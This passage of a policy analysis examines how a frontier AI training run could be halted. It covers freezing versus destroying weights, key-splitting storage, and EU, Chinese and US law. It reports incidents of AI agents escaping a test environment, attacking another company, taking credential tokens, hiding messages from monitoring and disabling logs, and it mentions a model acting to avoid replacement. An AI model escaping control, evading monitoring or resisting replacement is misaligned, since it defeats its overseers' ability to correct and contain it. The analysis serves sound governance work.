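Someone who steals a finished model avoids nearly all the cost of making it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, notes that a few GPUs can run such a model. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines a company discovering that a model already in use is extremely dangerous, for example because it can design biological weapons. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out.

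The company might also restart the model too soon. OpenAI's September escape came about three weeks after the company restarted its large RL run. Kahn reports that the agent got out through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. He reports no evidence that commercial pressure caused the restart, and a company can sincerely but wrongly believe it has fixed a problem. Destroying the July model would not have prevented the September escape, since OpenAI had other models to train.

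### What rebuilding would cost

Destroying every checkpoint leaves the developer with its data, code, experimental results and staff. It would have to repeat the final training run but not the research that led to it, and the research usually costs more than the run. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $480 million altogether.

Suppose a destroyed model took $500 million of computing to train, and better algorithms divide the computing needed for the same capability by *a* each year. After *t* years, an equally capable model would cost:

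cost = $500 million ÷ *aᵗ*

Barnett cites estimates of *a* that run from 3 to 60.

| Time since the original run | Cost if *a* = 3 | Cost if *a* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $500 million |
| 6 months | $289 million | $65 million |
| 1 year | $167 million | $8 million |
| 2 years | $56 million | $0.14 million |

Rebuilding is still a serious expense after two years at the slow rate, but a small company could afford it after one year at the fast rate. The table is based on constant computing prices and continued improvement in algorithms. A cap on research would make destroying checkpoints effective for longer if the cap also slowed progress at other companies.

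At first the developer would lose time more than money, because it would have to repeat both pretraining and RL, but it would lose much less of both if it kept an earlier checkpoint. The habits behind the break-in grew stronger during RL, so OpenAI could have destroyed the RL checkpoints, kept the base model and repeated the RL with different rewards. If RL accounted for half the computing, as it reportedly did for Grok 4, rebuilding would cost $250 million instead of $500 million. A developer could also use saved transcripts to train a new model to imitate the old one. Anyone drafting an order to destroy a model therefore has to specify whether it covers earlier checkpoints, derived models and the data the model generated.

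A rebuilt model would have similar abilities but different weights. The difference hardly matters for a product, but it is a serious problem for an investigation because the fault might not reappear.

### Proving that a model is gone

To destroy a model, a developer first has to find every copy. Barnett points out that large training runs keep many copies of the weights on different chips and save numerous checkpoints. There may be more copies in backups, on evaluation servers, with outside testers or in compressed versions that run on fewer chips. Deleting a file often just marks its disk space as available, so the developer also has to overwrite the data, destroy the drives or destroy the encryption key.

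Destroying the key is the quickest method because it makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. But it works only on copies that the developer encrypted. Chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who copied the weights at that point has a readable version. Replacing the keys later, as OpenAI began to do, does not help against a thief who has an old copy and the old key.

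It is much harder to convince an outsider that no copy of the weights remains. An inspector can watch a company shred its drives without learning whether another drive exists, and the weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even tamper-proof logs of a training run would not rule out another copy, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct the weights from physical signals the chips give off. The developer could do this more easily than anyone else, since it has the hardware.

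After the break-in, *…but have the weights left the server?* called on OpenAI to demonstrate that its model had not copied itself to someone else's computer. The author thought such copying was unlikely but wanted the same proof after every escape. Neither freezing nor destroying the developer's checkpoints would affect such a copy.

Barnett concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models. Once such a model exists, they would have to monitor what its developer runs, and could still miss a copy that had already left the developer. Prevention is a reasonable standard for rival states, which have little reason to trust each other. A regulator overseeing a domestic company can use inspections, sworn statements and reports from employees, and may accept some remaining doubt.

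### Storage that nobody can open alone

As an alternative to an ordinary archive or destruction, the company can encrypt one copy, destroy the others it knows about and divide the key among several holders. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained authentication tokens for the cloud service that managed some of OpenAI's digital secrets, so a key stored in an ordinary company system may not be safe from the models it is meant to lock away.

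In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key among several people. In a version where any two of three holders can recover the key, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives one point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 4*x*, the holders receive the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but one point is not enough because infinitely many lines pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and a special kind of arithmetic so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

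If the company, a regulator and an outside evaluator each held a share, the company could not restart the model alone, however strong the commercial pressure. The regulator could not seize the model and use it alone either. Any two of them could make the encrypted copy permanently unreadable by destroying their shares. The company could still secretly keep an unencrypted copy.

Storing checkpoints offline prevents hackers and AI agents from reaching them over the internet. A reader of Häggström's essay suggested keeping a dangerous model in a maximum-security offline facility, where safety researchers could study it until it was permanently deleted on a fixed date. The facility could be fairly small, since running a model takes few chips. It would still need guards and careful supervision, because the researchers would have to unlock the model to study it, and one of them could copy it.

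### Orders to preserve and orders to delete

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would require a company to preserve a model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did) "as soon as practicable" if the Department of Homeland Security issued an emergency order after a serious AI incident. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day. Preservation also keeps the company's right to appeal meaningful, because a court that lifts a shutdown order cannot restore a destroyed model.

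The clause does not specify how long the company must keep the weights or how well it must guard them. It also omits the optimizer state, so a company could comply and still be unable to resume training smoothly, though the weights alone would be enough for most investigations. The bill would cover only companies that offer their technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI would presumably qualify through its public models, but it is unclear whether the clause would then protect a model it had never released.

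The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has instead required companies to destroy models. In 2021 it settled a case against the photo storage company Everalbum, which it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos from closed accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and also the models it had built with users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition in its stores, also required the company to tell third parties to delete what they had built from the images.

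These cases show that an American regulator can get a company to delete a model as well as the data used to train it. But the companies agreed to the orders in settlements, and the orders were meant to keep them from profiting from data they should not have had or used. Everalbum could have immediately trained a similar model on lawful data. An order meant to remove a dangerous capability would have to prevent such retraining. The FTC also relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied, which is far weaker than the proof Barnett has in mind.

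If a regulator wanted to delete a model that was also evidence in an investigation, deletion would have to wait until the investigation no longer needed the weights. A law that provided for both preservation and deletion should say who decides when that is.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, cover every model the company has released and, from then on, every model it deploys for "significant internal use." Anthropic will keep these models' weights for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus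 3*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise to keep weights as going beyond anything at other AI companies.

The promise can therefore cover a model that Anthropic never releases, but not every checkpoint of a halted run. In the Northlake example, it would probably protect the August snapshot of Heron that engineers used every day, but it would not protect a pretraining checkpoint that nobody had used. Anthropic does not define "significant," and such a promise might not have covered OpenAI's research model, because only a small number of employees used it.

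Anthropic made the promise partly for safety reasons. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 took harmful actions to avoid replacement when it had no other option. A model that expects to be stored may have less reason to resist a halt than one that expects to be destroyed. Häggström finds this misguided, arguing that people should never build an AI system that they have to placate. That is a good argument against building the model, but it is less helpful once the model exists and someone has to switch it off. Häggström's worry about theft is harder to answer. Anthropic's promise contains no exception for a model too dangerous to keep, and Häggström thinks the company should not have made it.

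### Whether deletion could wrong the model

Anthropic also gives a moral reason, which it calls its most speculative. It says models "might have morally relevant preferences or experiences" that retirement and replacement could affect. Anthropic says that keeping the weights avoids "irreversibly closing any doors" and that it could make a model available again. Häggström thinks the possibility that AI can be sentient justifies some precaution, without trying to settle the question.

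In the discussion on Mowshowitz's site, a skeptic replied that current models are "a stateless bag of floating point numbers," which companies copy and kill off a billion times a day. On this view, there is no continuing subject for deletion to harm. Another participant compared the models to people with Korsakoff syndrome, who cannot form lasting new memories. Such people plainly have moral status, so a lack of lasting memory does not by itself rule out moral status for a model, though the comparison does not show that models have experiences.

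The skeptic's point about copies is stronger for checkpoints. Training runs routinely save checkpoints and later discard them, and Anthropic's promise does not stop this. Anyone who thinks it wrong to destroy a halted run's last checkpoint has to explain why discarding the earlier ones was acceptable. One possible answer is that a later checkpoint contains most of what the earlier ones did, so keeping one checkpoint makes it possible to run something very similar. A precautionary argument would then support keeping a single secure copy, but not if doing so put people at risk.

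### When to freeze and when to destroy

Freezing is better when the company can protect the files and the model is no more dangerous than others that people can already use, because a thief would gain little from it and investigators might still learn something. Freezing also makes sense when the halt is based on a suspicion, since the company can still destroy the model later but could not recover it once destroyed. If the main worry is that the company will give in to commercial pressure, dividing the key is a better remedy than destruction, because a company determined to continue could train the model again.

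Destroying the checkpoints is better when a stolen copy could cause a catastrophe, nobody else has a comparable model and the company cannot trust its own storage. The case for destroying them is strongest soon after the halt, because a stolen copy saves a thief less money as training gets cheaper. In the table's fast case, a model that would save a thief $500 million at first would save only $8 million after one year. A company that has kept a model safe that long has less reason to destroy it. But investigators also need the model most in the first months, so the deletion date should allow time for a short, closely supervised investigation and not be years away.

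When Northlake found an intruder in its storage network in May, it could have moved one checkpoint offline and destroyed the rest, though that would not have recovered anything the intruder had already taken. In September, when Heron was switching off activity logs, Northlake had more reason to keep several checkpoints, because comparing them could show when the behavior began.

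## Research and pre-market exemptions in EU and Chinese law

The EU and China both regulate AI mainly as something a company supplies to others, and both exempt work done before then. In the EU, a company that uses its own unreleased model may already have legal duties, but China's main rules on generative AI do not apply until the company offers the model to the public.

### The EU's research exemptions

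The EU's AI Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market (supplies it in the Union for the first time) or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union," so the Act can cover a company that has no customers.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system until a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research, and this exemption continues to apply while researchers use them.

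Article 2(8) matters more for a halt because it appears to exempt pretraining, RL and testing from the Act, although Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, considers it unclear whether it covers all of them. Other EU law still applies to these activities. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's rules on such tests concern planned trials of high-risk systems, so they probably would not cover an evaluation whose agents reached the internet against the company's wishes, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in.

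Kwon and Casper read Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act as exempting systems built for purposes such as safety experiments, but not systems that speed up the development of commercial models. Recital 25, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, supports this reading. It separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system goes into service.

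Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented work. That law defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it treats work to scale up production as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small model to lie so that researchers can study lying would be scientific research, while using a model to make a company's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented.

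Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and purely scientific, so size alone cannot determine whether a project counts as scientific research. EU data protection law defines scientific research to include applied and privately funded work, and an AI company could cite that definition to argue for a wider exemption. But the company would have to show that research was the model's "sole purpose," which would be difficult if its engineers also used the model to write code for products.

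### How a general-purpose model comes under the Act

The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and becomes part of a system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. Article 2 covers companies that put systems into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The Act's definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

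This wording is the basis for the view that the model duties do not apply to internal use, on the grounds that a model that never leaves the company is never placed on the market. Pistillo sets out this argument and concedes that the text seems on the surface to leave no doubt, but rejects the argument.

The main argument that the EU AI Act covers internal models rests on Recital 97. Under that recital, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model can do little AI research until the company connects it to code, tools and chips, so most internal models in serious use would qualify. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have the odd result that the Act covers a company's weaker internal systems but not its most powerful ones.

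However, Recital 97 also exempts "purely internal processes" from the model duties if they are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption is probably a company's best argument, though Pistillo quotes it only in a footnote. A company could say that its research agent is not essential to any product, since customers use a different model. A regulator could answer that the agent is essential if it writes the training code for that model.

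The next sentence of the recital may settle the dispute for frontier models. It says that models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, should "always be subject to the relevant obligations." The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a frontier developer probably could not rely on the passage about internal processes.

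But a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it. Pistillo uses this principle to dismiss a loosely worded phrase in Recital 109 that would widen the research exemption. A company could use the same principle against Recital 97 by arguing that Article 2 deliberately omits putting models into service. The central legal question is therefore whether Recital 97 explains Article 2 or contradicts it. Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested.

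The Act also requires a connection to the EU. A company in California could come under the Act by giving an internal system to staff in its Paris office. Pistillo argues that the Act could also apply if the company ran the system in California and sent the results to Paris for staff to use. The Act would not apply if the company kept both the system and its output out of the EU.

The uncertainty about internal use also exists outside the EU. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

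### What the Code of Practice asks during development

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes how companies that sign it will meet their duties under the Act. For models with systemic risk, it covers the model's whole life, including development before release. Signatories may continue developing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

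The Code is the closest the EU rules come to a duty to halt a training run. A signatory that found an unacceptable risk halfway through RL would have to reduce the risk or stop. But the company sets its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, much as it does in its safety framework. The Code is also weaker than a law. According to the preamble to the EU's 2026 amendment of the Act, such codes have "limited legal effect," and following one does not create a presumption of compliance.

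The Code's requirements for development can be reconciled with Article 2(8), which exempts development, if the Code applies only to models that come under the Act at some point. A company that intends to release a model would then have to manage the model's risks from the start, and the Commission could later ask how it had done so. If the company abandoned the model before anyone used it, the requirements would never become enforceable. Even if the company planned to release the model, the Commission would have little basis for acting during the first training run.

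Kwon and Casper identify three gaps through which internal models can escape regulation: unclear scope, assessments fixed in time, and regulators' lack of information. The dispute over Recital 97 is an example of the first. The Code handles timing better than a rule requiring one test before release, because signatories must reassess a model when its training compute, inference or tool access changes materially. But the company decides which changes are material. If engineers retrain an internal model every day and give it one new tool a week, each change may look immaterial even though together they make the model much more capable.

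The lack of information is harder to fix. Signatories must give regulators a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. The report covers how they have used the model to develop other models and how they plan to improve it over the next six months. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which describes the company's procedures rather than the model.

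Signatories must also report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. The Commission should therefore hear about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not necessarily about an earlier test showing that the model was capable of one. The report may arrive after the best time for a halt.

### Whether the Commission could stop a run

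The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission (2025) said enforcement would start on August 2, 2026. That date was two weeks after OpenAI discovered what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

The Commission can now ask a company for documents under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition of the Act. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's edition, its AI Office can evaluate a model, for which the Commission can request access to the model and its source code. Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can request that a company:

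- comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the Union;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures. They are the least useful against a training run, because a model in training is not yet available to anyone and has no users. The power to order compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, so a company could comply without stopping anything. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to reduce systemic risk.

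The Commission's power to request risk reduction under Article 93 is the most promising basis for a halt. The article does not limit what the Commission may ask for, so the Commission could arguably ask a company to pause further RL on a model the company already sells. The argument is weaker for a model used only in-house, because it depends on Recital 97. Article 2(8) appears to prevent the Commission from using this power on a new model still in its first training run.

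Even where the power applies, using it is slow. The AI Office has to consult a board of member states' representatives, obtain access to the model and carry out the evaluation before the Commission can ask for anything. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. Neither article provides for an emergency order. By comparison, OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A short RL run could easily finish before the AI Office had begun its evaluation.

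Binding commitments may be the most realistic way to obtain a halt. A company that wanted to keep selling its current model in Europe might agree to hold back its next RL run, even if the Commission could not have ordered it to. If the Commission then made that promise binding, the promise would be harder to withdraw than the voluntary halts of 2026.

### New powers over in-house systems

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from July 27, 2026. It left Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 93 unchanged but gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including those the company uses itself. A coding agent that runs on an unreleased model could be such a system if the company has put the agent into service in the EU.

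The AI Office can now inspect a company's premises in the EU, demand access to its systems and require it to keep relevant data and documents. A retention order might help preserve logs, and perhaps checkpoints, for an investigation. Inspectors can also seal business premises for as long as an inspection requires. Sealing a data center would probably interrupt any training run inside it, but the power exists to protect evidence, and a court might object if officials used it to halt development.

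If the AI Office finds that a company has broken the Act, it can order a remedy. It can also use the corrective measures in the EU's general law on market surveillance, which include making a product inoperable. In principle, the power to make a product inoperable is stronger than any power in Article 93, because it could end a system's use inside the company.

The AI Office may be able to inspect a dangerous internal system but have no grounds to shut it down, because the company may not have broken any rule. The Act bans certain practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as biometrics and justice. These rules probably don't cover an internal agent that designs AI experiments, however dangerous it is. The amendment also postponed most high-risk duties, from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, and from August 2027 to August 2028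 for systems built into regulated products.

A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or up to $5 million a day for a company with annual turnover of $36.5 billion. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle costs about $6.6 million a day at the transaction price from October, so the daily penalty alone might not persuade such a company to stop a large run. The AI Office could also impose a separate fine, and few companies would want an open conflict with a regulator that controls their access to the European market.

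### China's exemption for in-house use

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The EU's exemption for development in Article 2(8) ends when a company starts using a model, and its exemption in Article 2(6) covers only scientific research. The Chinese exemption has neither limit, so a Chinese developer could use an unreleased model throughout its business, for commercial purposes, and remain outside the Measures.

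Before offering a public service that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Officials can later require changes to the service or suspend it. These rules give the government considerable control over release, but none over a model the company does not release.

China's rules on ethics review apply earlier, to research itself. Under trial measures that the Ministry of Science and Technology and other agencies issued in 2023, companies whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee, which reviews projects before they begin and checks on them afterward. The committee can suspend or end a project it has approved. Outside experts must also conduct a second review of some work, including the development of algorithms that can mobilize public opinion and of highly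 autonomous decision systems for settings that involve safety or health risks.

Formally, this is a more direct power to halt development than anything in the EU AI Act. But the committee usually belongs to the company whose project it would have to stop, a weakness it shares with the internal boards that Stix and colleagues propose. A general-purpose model that turns out to be good at hacking may also fit none of the categories that require outside review. In August 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft of separate ethics rules for AI.

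China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds an article on AI that commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical standards and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The article states policy and does not give officials a specific power to stop a training run. The law's older duties to respond to and report security incidents apply to companies' networks, so they could apply if an internal model broke into a computer system, but are less likely to apply to a worrying test result. Chinese officials can also put informal pressure on companies, so the government may be able to stop more than the written rules provide for.

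### A dangerous model that never leaves the company

Suppose Northlake decides never to release Heron, which it trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its engineers have been using a snapshot of the model since August, while reinforcement learning continues. In September, a test shows that Heron can break into well-protected networks without human help. Nobody outside the company has been harmed. The table compares what officials could do if Northlake were in Dublin or in Shanghai.

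| Stage | Northlake in Dublin | Northlake in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, April to July | No power under the AI Act to stop the run | No power under the Interim Measures; Northlake's ethics committee could suspend the project if the review rules cover it |
| In-house use, from August | The Commission could arguably evaluate Heron and request safeguards; the AI Office could inspect the system | Same as during pretraining |
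| Public release, if Northlake changed its mind | The Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall Heron | Officials could refuse to clear the service, or suspend it later |

In Dublin, the Commission would first have to learn of the test. Northlake might not have to report it, since a test result is not a serious incident, so the Commission would probably hear of it from an employee or from Northlake itself. The AI Office could then demand documents and begin an evaluation. If the evaluation confirmed the danger, the Commission could ask Northlake to withdraw the snapshot from its engineers, and perhaps to pause the RL run that was making Heron more capable. Northlake could reply that Heron serves purely internal processes. The Commission would answer that the model poses systemic risk, and the courts might have to decide.

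If Northlake had signed the Code of Practice, it would have promised not to continue when it judged the risk unacceptable. That promise could take effect on the day of the test, months before the Commission was ready to act, but Northlake would be judging the risk by its own criteria.

The Commission's case depends heavily on the August snapshot. If Northlake had kept Heron in testing and not let engineers use it for ordinary work, Article 2(8) would probably still exempt the model in September, even though it would be just as capable of breaking into networks. A company that wanted to avoid the Act would therefore have a reason to call internal use testing for as long as it could. Pretraining for Heron's successor, due to start in October, would be exempt either way.

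In Shanghai, the use of the snapshot would make no difference under the Interim Measures. Northlake's ethics committee could order a halt within hours if it had jurisdiction and was willing to overrule the company's managers. If it did nothing, officials would have to rely on the ethics rules, general security law or informal pressure.

If Northlake were an American company with a small office in Dublin, it could avoid most of the EU's demands by cutting off that office. Its engineers in California could keep using Heron, and the RL run could continue, as long as the company kept the system and its output out of Europe.

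## What American laws and bills reach before release

A company that keeps an unreleased model out of Europe can avoid most of the EU's AI Act. An American company must still follow American law, but Congress has not passed an AI safety law. California and New York have, and both require large developers to manage the risks of using their own models, but neither lets an official order a halt.

### California's rules on internal use

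SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text archived by AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute for reinforcement learning. Its duties on internal use apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

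Each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally."

The law does not define "extensively." A model that most of a company's engineers use every day would surely qualify. The long-running model that OpenAI gave to a limited group of staff might not have qualified, even though it found a way out of its test environment.

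SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company has to publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model. For internal use, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

The office has no power to respond by stopping the model. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, less than the cost of leaving 100,000 H100s idle for four hours. SB 53 mentions injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

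SB 53 could still support a halt indirectly, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. If the framework includes a promise to pause at a certain threshold, the attorney general could seek a penalty from a company that did not pause. But the company can remove the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law would not prevent a change like the one Anthropic made in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause.

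Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in was such an incident. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so the exemption might not apply. It is harder to say whether the agents' secret accounts and message channels amounted to deceiving OpenAI.

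### New York's faster reports

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended RAISE Act includes the same duty to manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it can cover an unreleased model if the company builds or runs it in the state. A company that builds and runs its model elsewhere could argue that the act does not apply until it offers the model to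 New Yorkers.

One important difference, noted by the law firm Davis Polk, is that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. OpenAI discovered the break-in on July 19 and shut down the last known copy of the research model on July 29. If the incident had qualified and the deadline had run from the discovery, New York would have received a report by July 22, while copies were still running. California might not have received one until August 3. But New York officials, like California's, could only have asked OpenAI to stop.

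Congress could also override both laws. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily preempt certain state laws.

### The shutdown duty that California rejected

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under the bill, developers could not have started training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million unless they could carry out a "full shutdown." The bill defined this to include stopping training and every copy and derivative of the model that the developer controlled.

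SB 1047 would also have required a developer to write down the conditions under which it would shut a model down. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down their customers' training runs, which would have partly solved the problem of rented chips. The bill would have barred a developer from using a model for anything beyond training and evaluation if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

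Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. His objection, which resembles the argument that danger depends mainly on use, was more persuasive in 2024, before models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. When California's legislature returned to the subject in 2025, it left out the shutdown duty.

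### What the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials stop

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer than any other bill to reviving this duty. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Politico (2026) reported that it would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow AI models that the government considered too dangerous. But under the bill's text, the department could issue an order only after determining that a serious incident "has occurred," so a frightening test result would not be enough.

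The bill lists four things a company must be able to do: stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The list does not include stopping training. An order to stop inference would still halt most RL, but not pretraining.

Two other phrases might extend the department's power to pretraining. An order may require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the four listed actions are only examples. The department must also consider requiring companies to be able to throttle a system's "compute allocation," which could include the chips used to train it. But the bill calls such measures "deployment corrections," and a court might conclude that Congress meant to cover only systems in use. Adding "pause training" to the listed actions would make clear that the power covers pretraining.

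The bill also covers only AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour per H100, a training run on 100,000 H100s would pass that threshold after about 15 days. Before then, the unfinished model might not be covered unless the department also counted the computing used in the experiments that led to it.

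### Testing and the Hugging Face break-in

The draft is dated July 13, six days before OpenAI discovered the break-in, so its authors cannot have written it with that case in mind. The bill defines four kinds of incident that would allow an order:

| Incident | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| The system interferes with an instruction to shut down | Doubtful, since staff were able to end the agents' jobs |
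| Unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | No |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring | Possibly, since the agents exchanged messages through improvised channels |
| The system pursues a goal that its developer did not intend | Probably, since the agents attacked another company to find out how OpenAI was grading them |

However, none of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the company could argue that everything they did was part of the test.

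The department could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by the time they attacked Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," which might not have to be controlled. Lieu evidently wants the bill to cover such cases. CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes him in August citing hacks by advanced models as the reason for urgency. Adding a sentence that ends the exemption once a system leaves its test environment would make the text match that aim.

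There are good reasons to keep some exemption for testing. Researchers need to find out whether a model will resist shutdown, and they might avoid the experiment if an alarming result could lead to a federal order. An exemption limited to contained tests would protect this work without covering an attack on another company.

### A model that nobody outside can use

The bill covers only companies that offer their technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. If Northlake built Heron only for its own research and sold nothing, the bill would not apply, however dangerous Heron became.

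Now suppose Northlake earned $600 million last year from an older model and keeps Heron in-house. On one reading, the older model makes Northlake a covered company, and the department can order Northlake to shut down any system that cost enough to develop, including Heron. The definition of a covered system depends only on the system's computing cost, not on whether anyone outside the company can use it.

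On the other reading, the revenue threshold applies to each system separately. The bill refers to revenue from "such technology," and Northlake has earned nothing from Heron, so Heron would be exempt. It would stay exempt after its release until the start of the year after it earned $500 million in a calendar year. Congress is unlikely to want a kill switch that doesn't work on the newest models, so the first reading seems better. The first reading would also cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, unless the exemption for testing applied.

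The department could remove some of this doubt itself, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It could try to extend the law to companies with no outside customers, but those companies might argue in court that an agency cannot drop a condition Congress wrote into the statute.

### Obeying, appealing and ending an order

The maximum penalty for defying an emergency order, $20 million a day, is about three times the daily cost of idling 100,000 H100s. It would therefore put more pressure on a company to stop a large run than the EU's daily penalties would. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The request would not suspend the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

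The bill does not specify how long an order lasts or what a company must do to have it lifted. The department could set conditions in each order, such as a successful test of new security controls. Without such conditions, a company that had repaired the fault might not know whether it could resume, and officials might keep the order in place to avoid blame for another incident.

By late October, the bill had 12 cosponsors in the U.S. House, two of them Republicans, but it was still in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in 2026. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

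### A bill that acts at release

Another federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give officials more information before release but no better way to stop development. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and weights.

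A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access, so a company that trained a model and used it only internally would not face this fine. The threat could still influence development at a company that planned to sell its model, because refusing to cooperate would delay the sale, but it would have little effect on a company that wanted the model mainly to speed up its own research.

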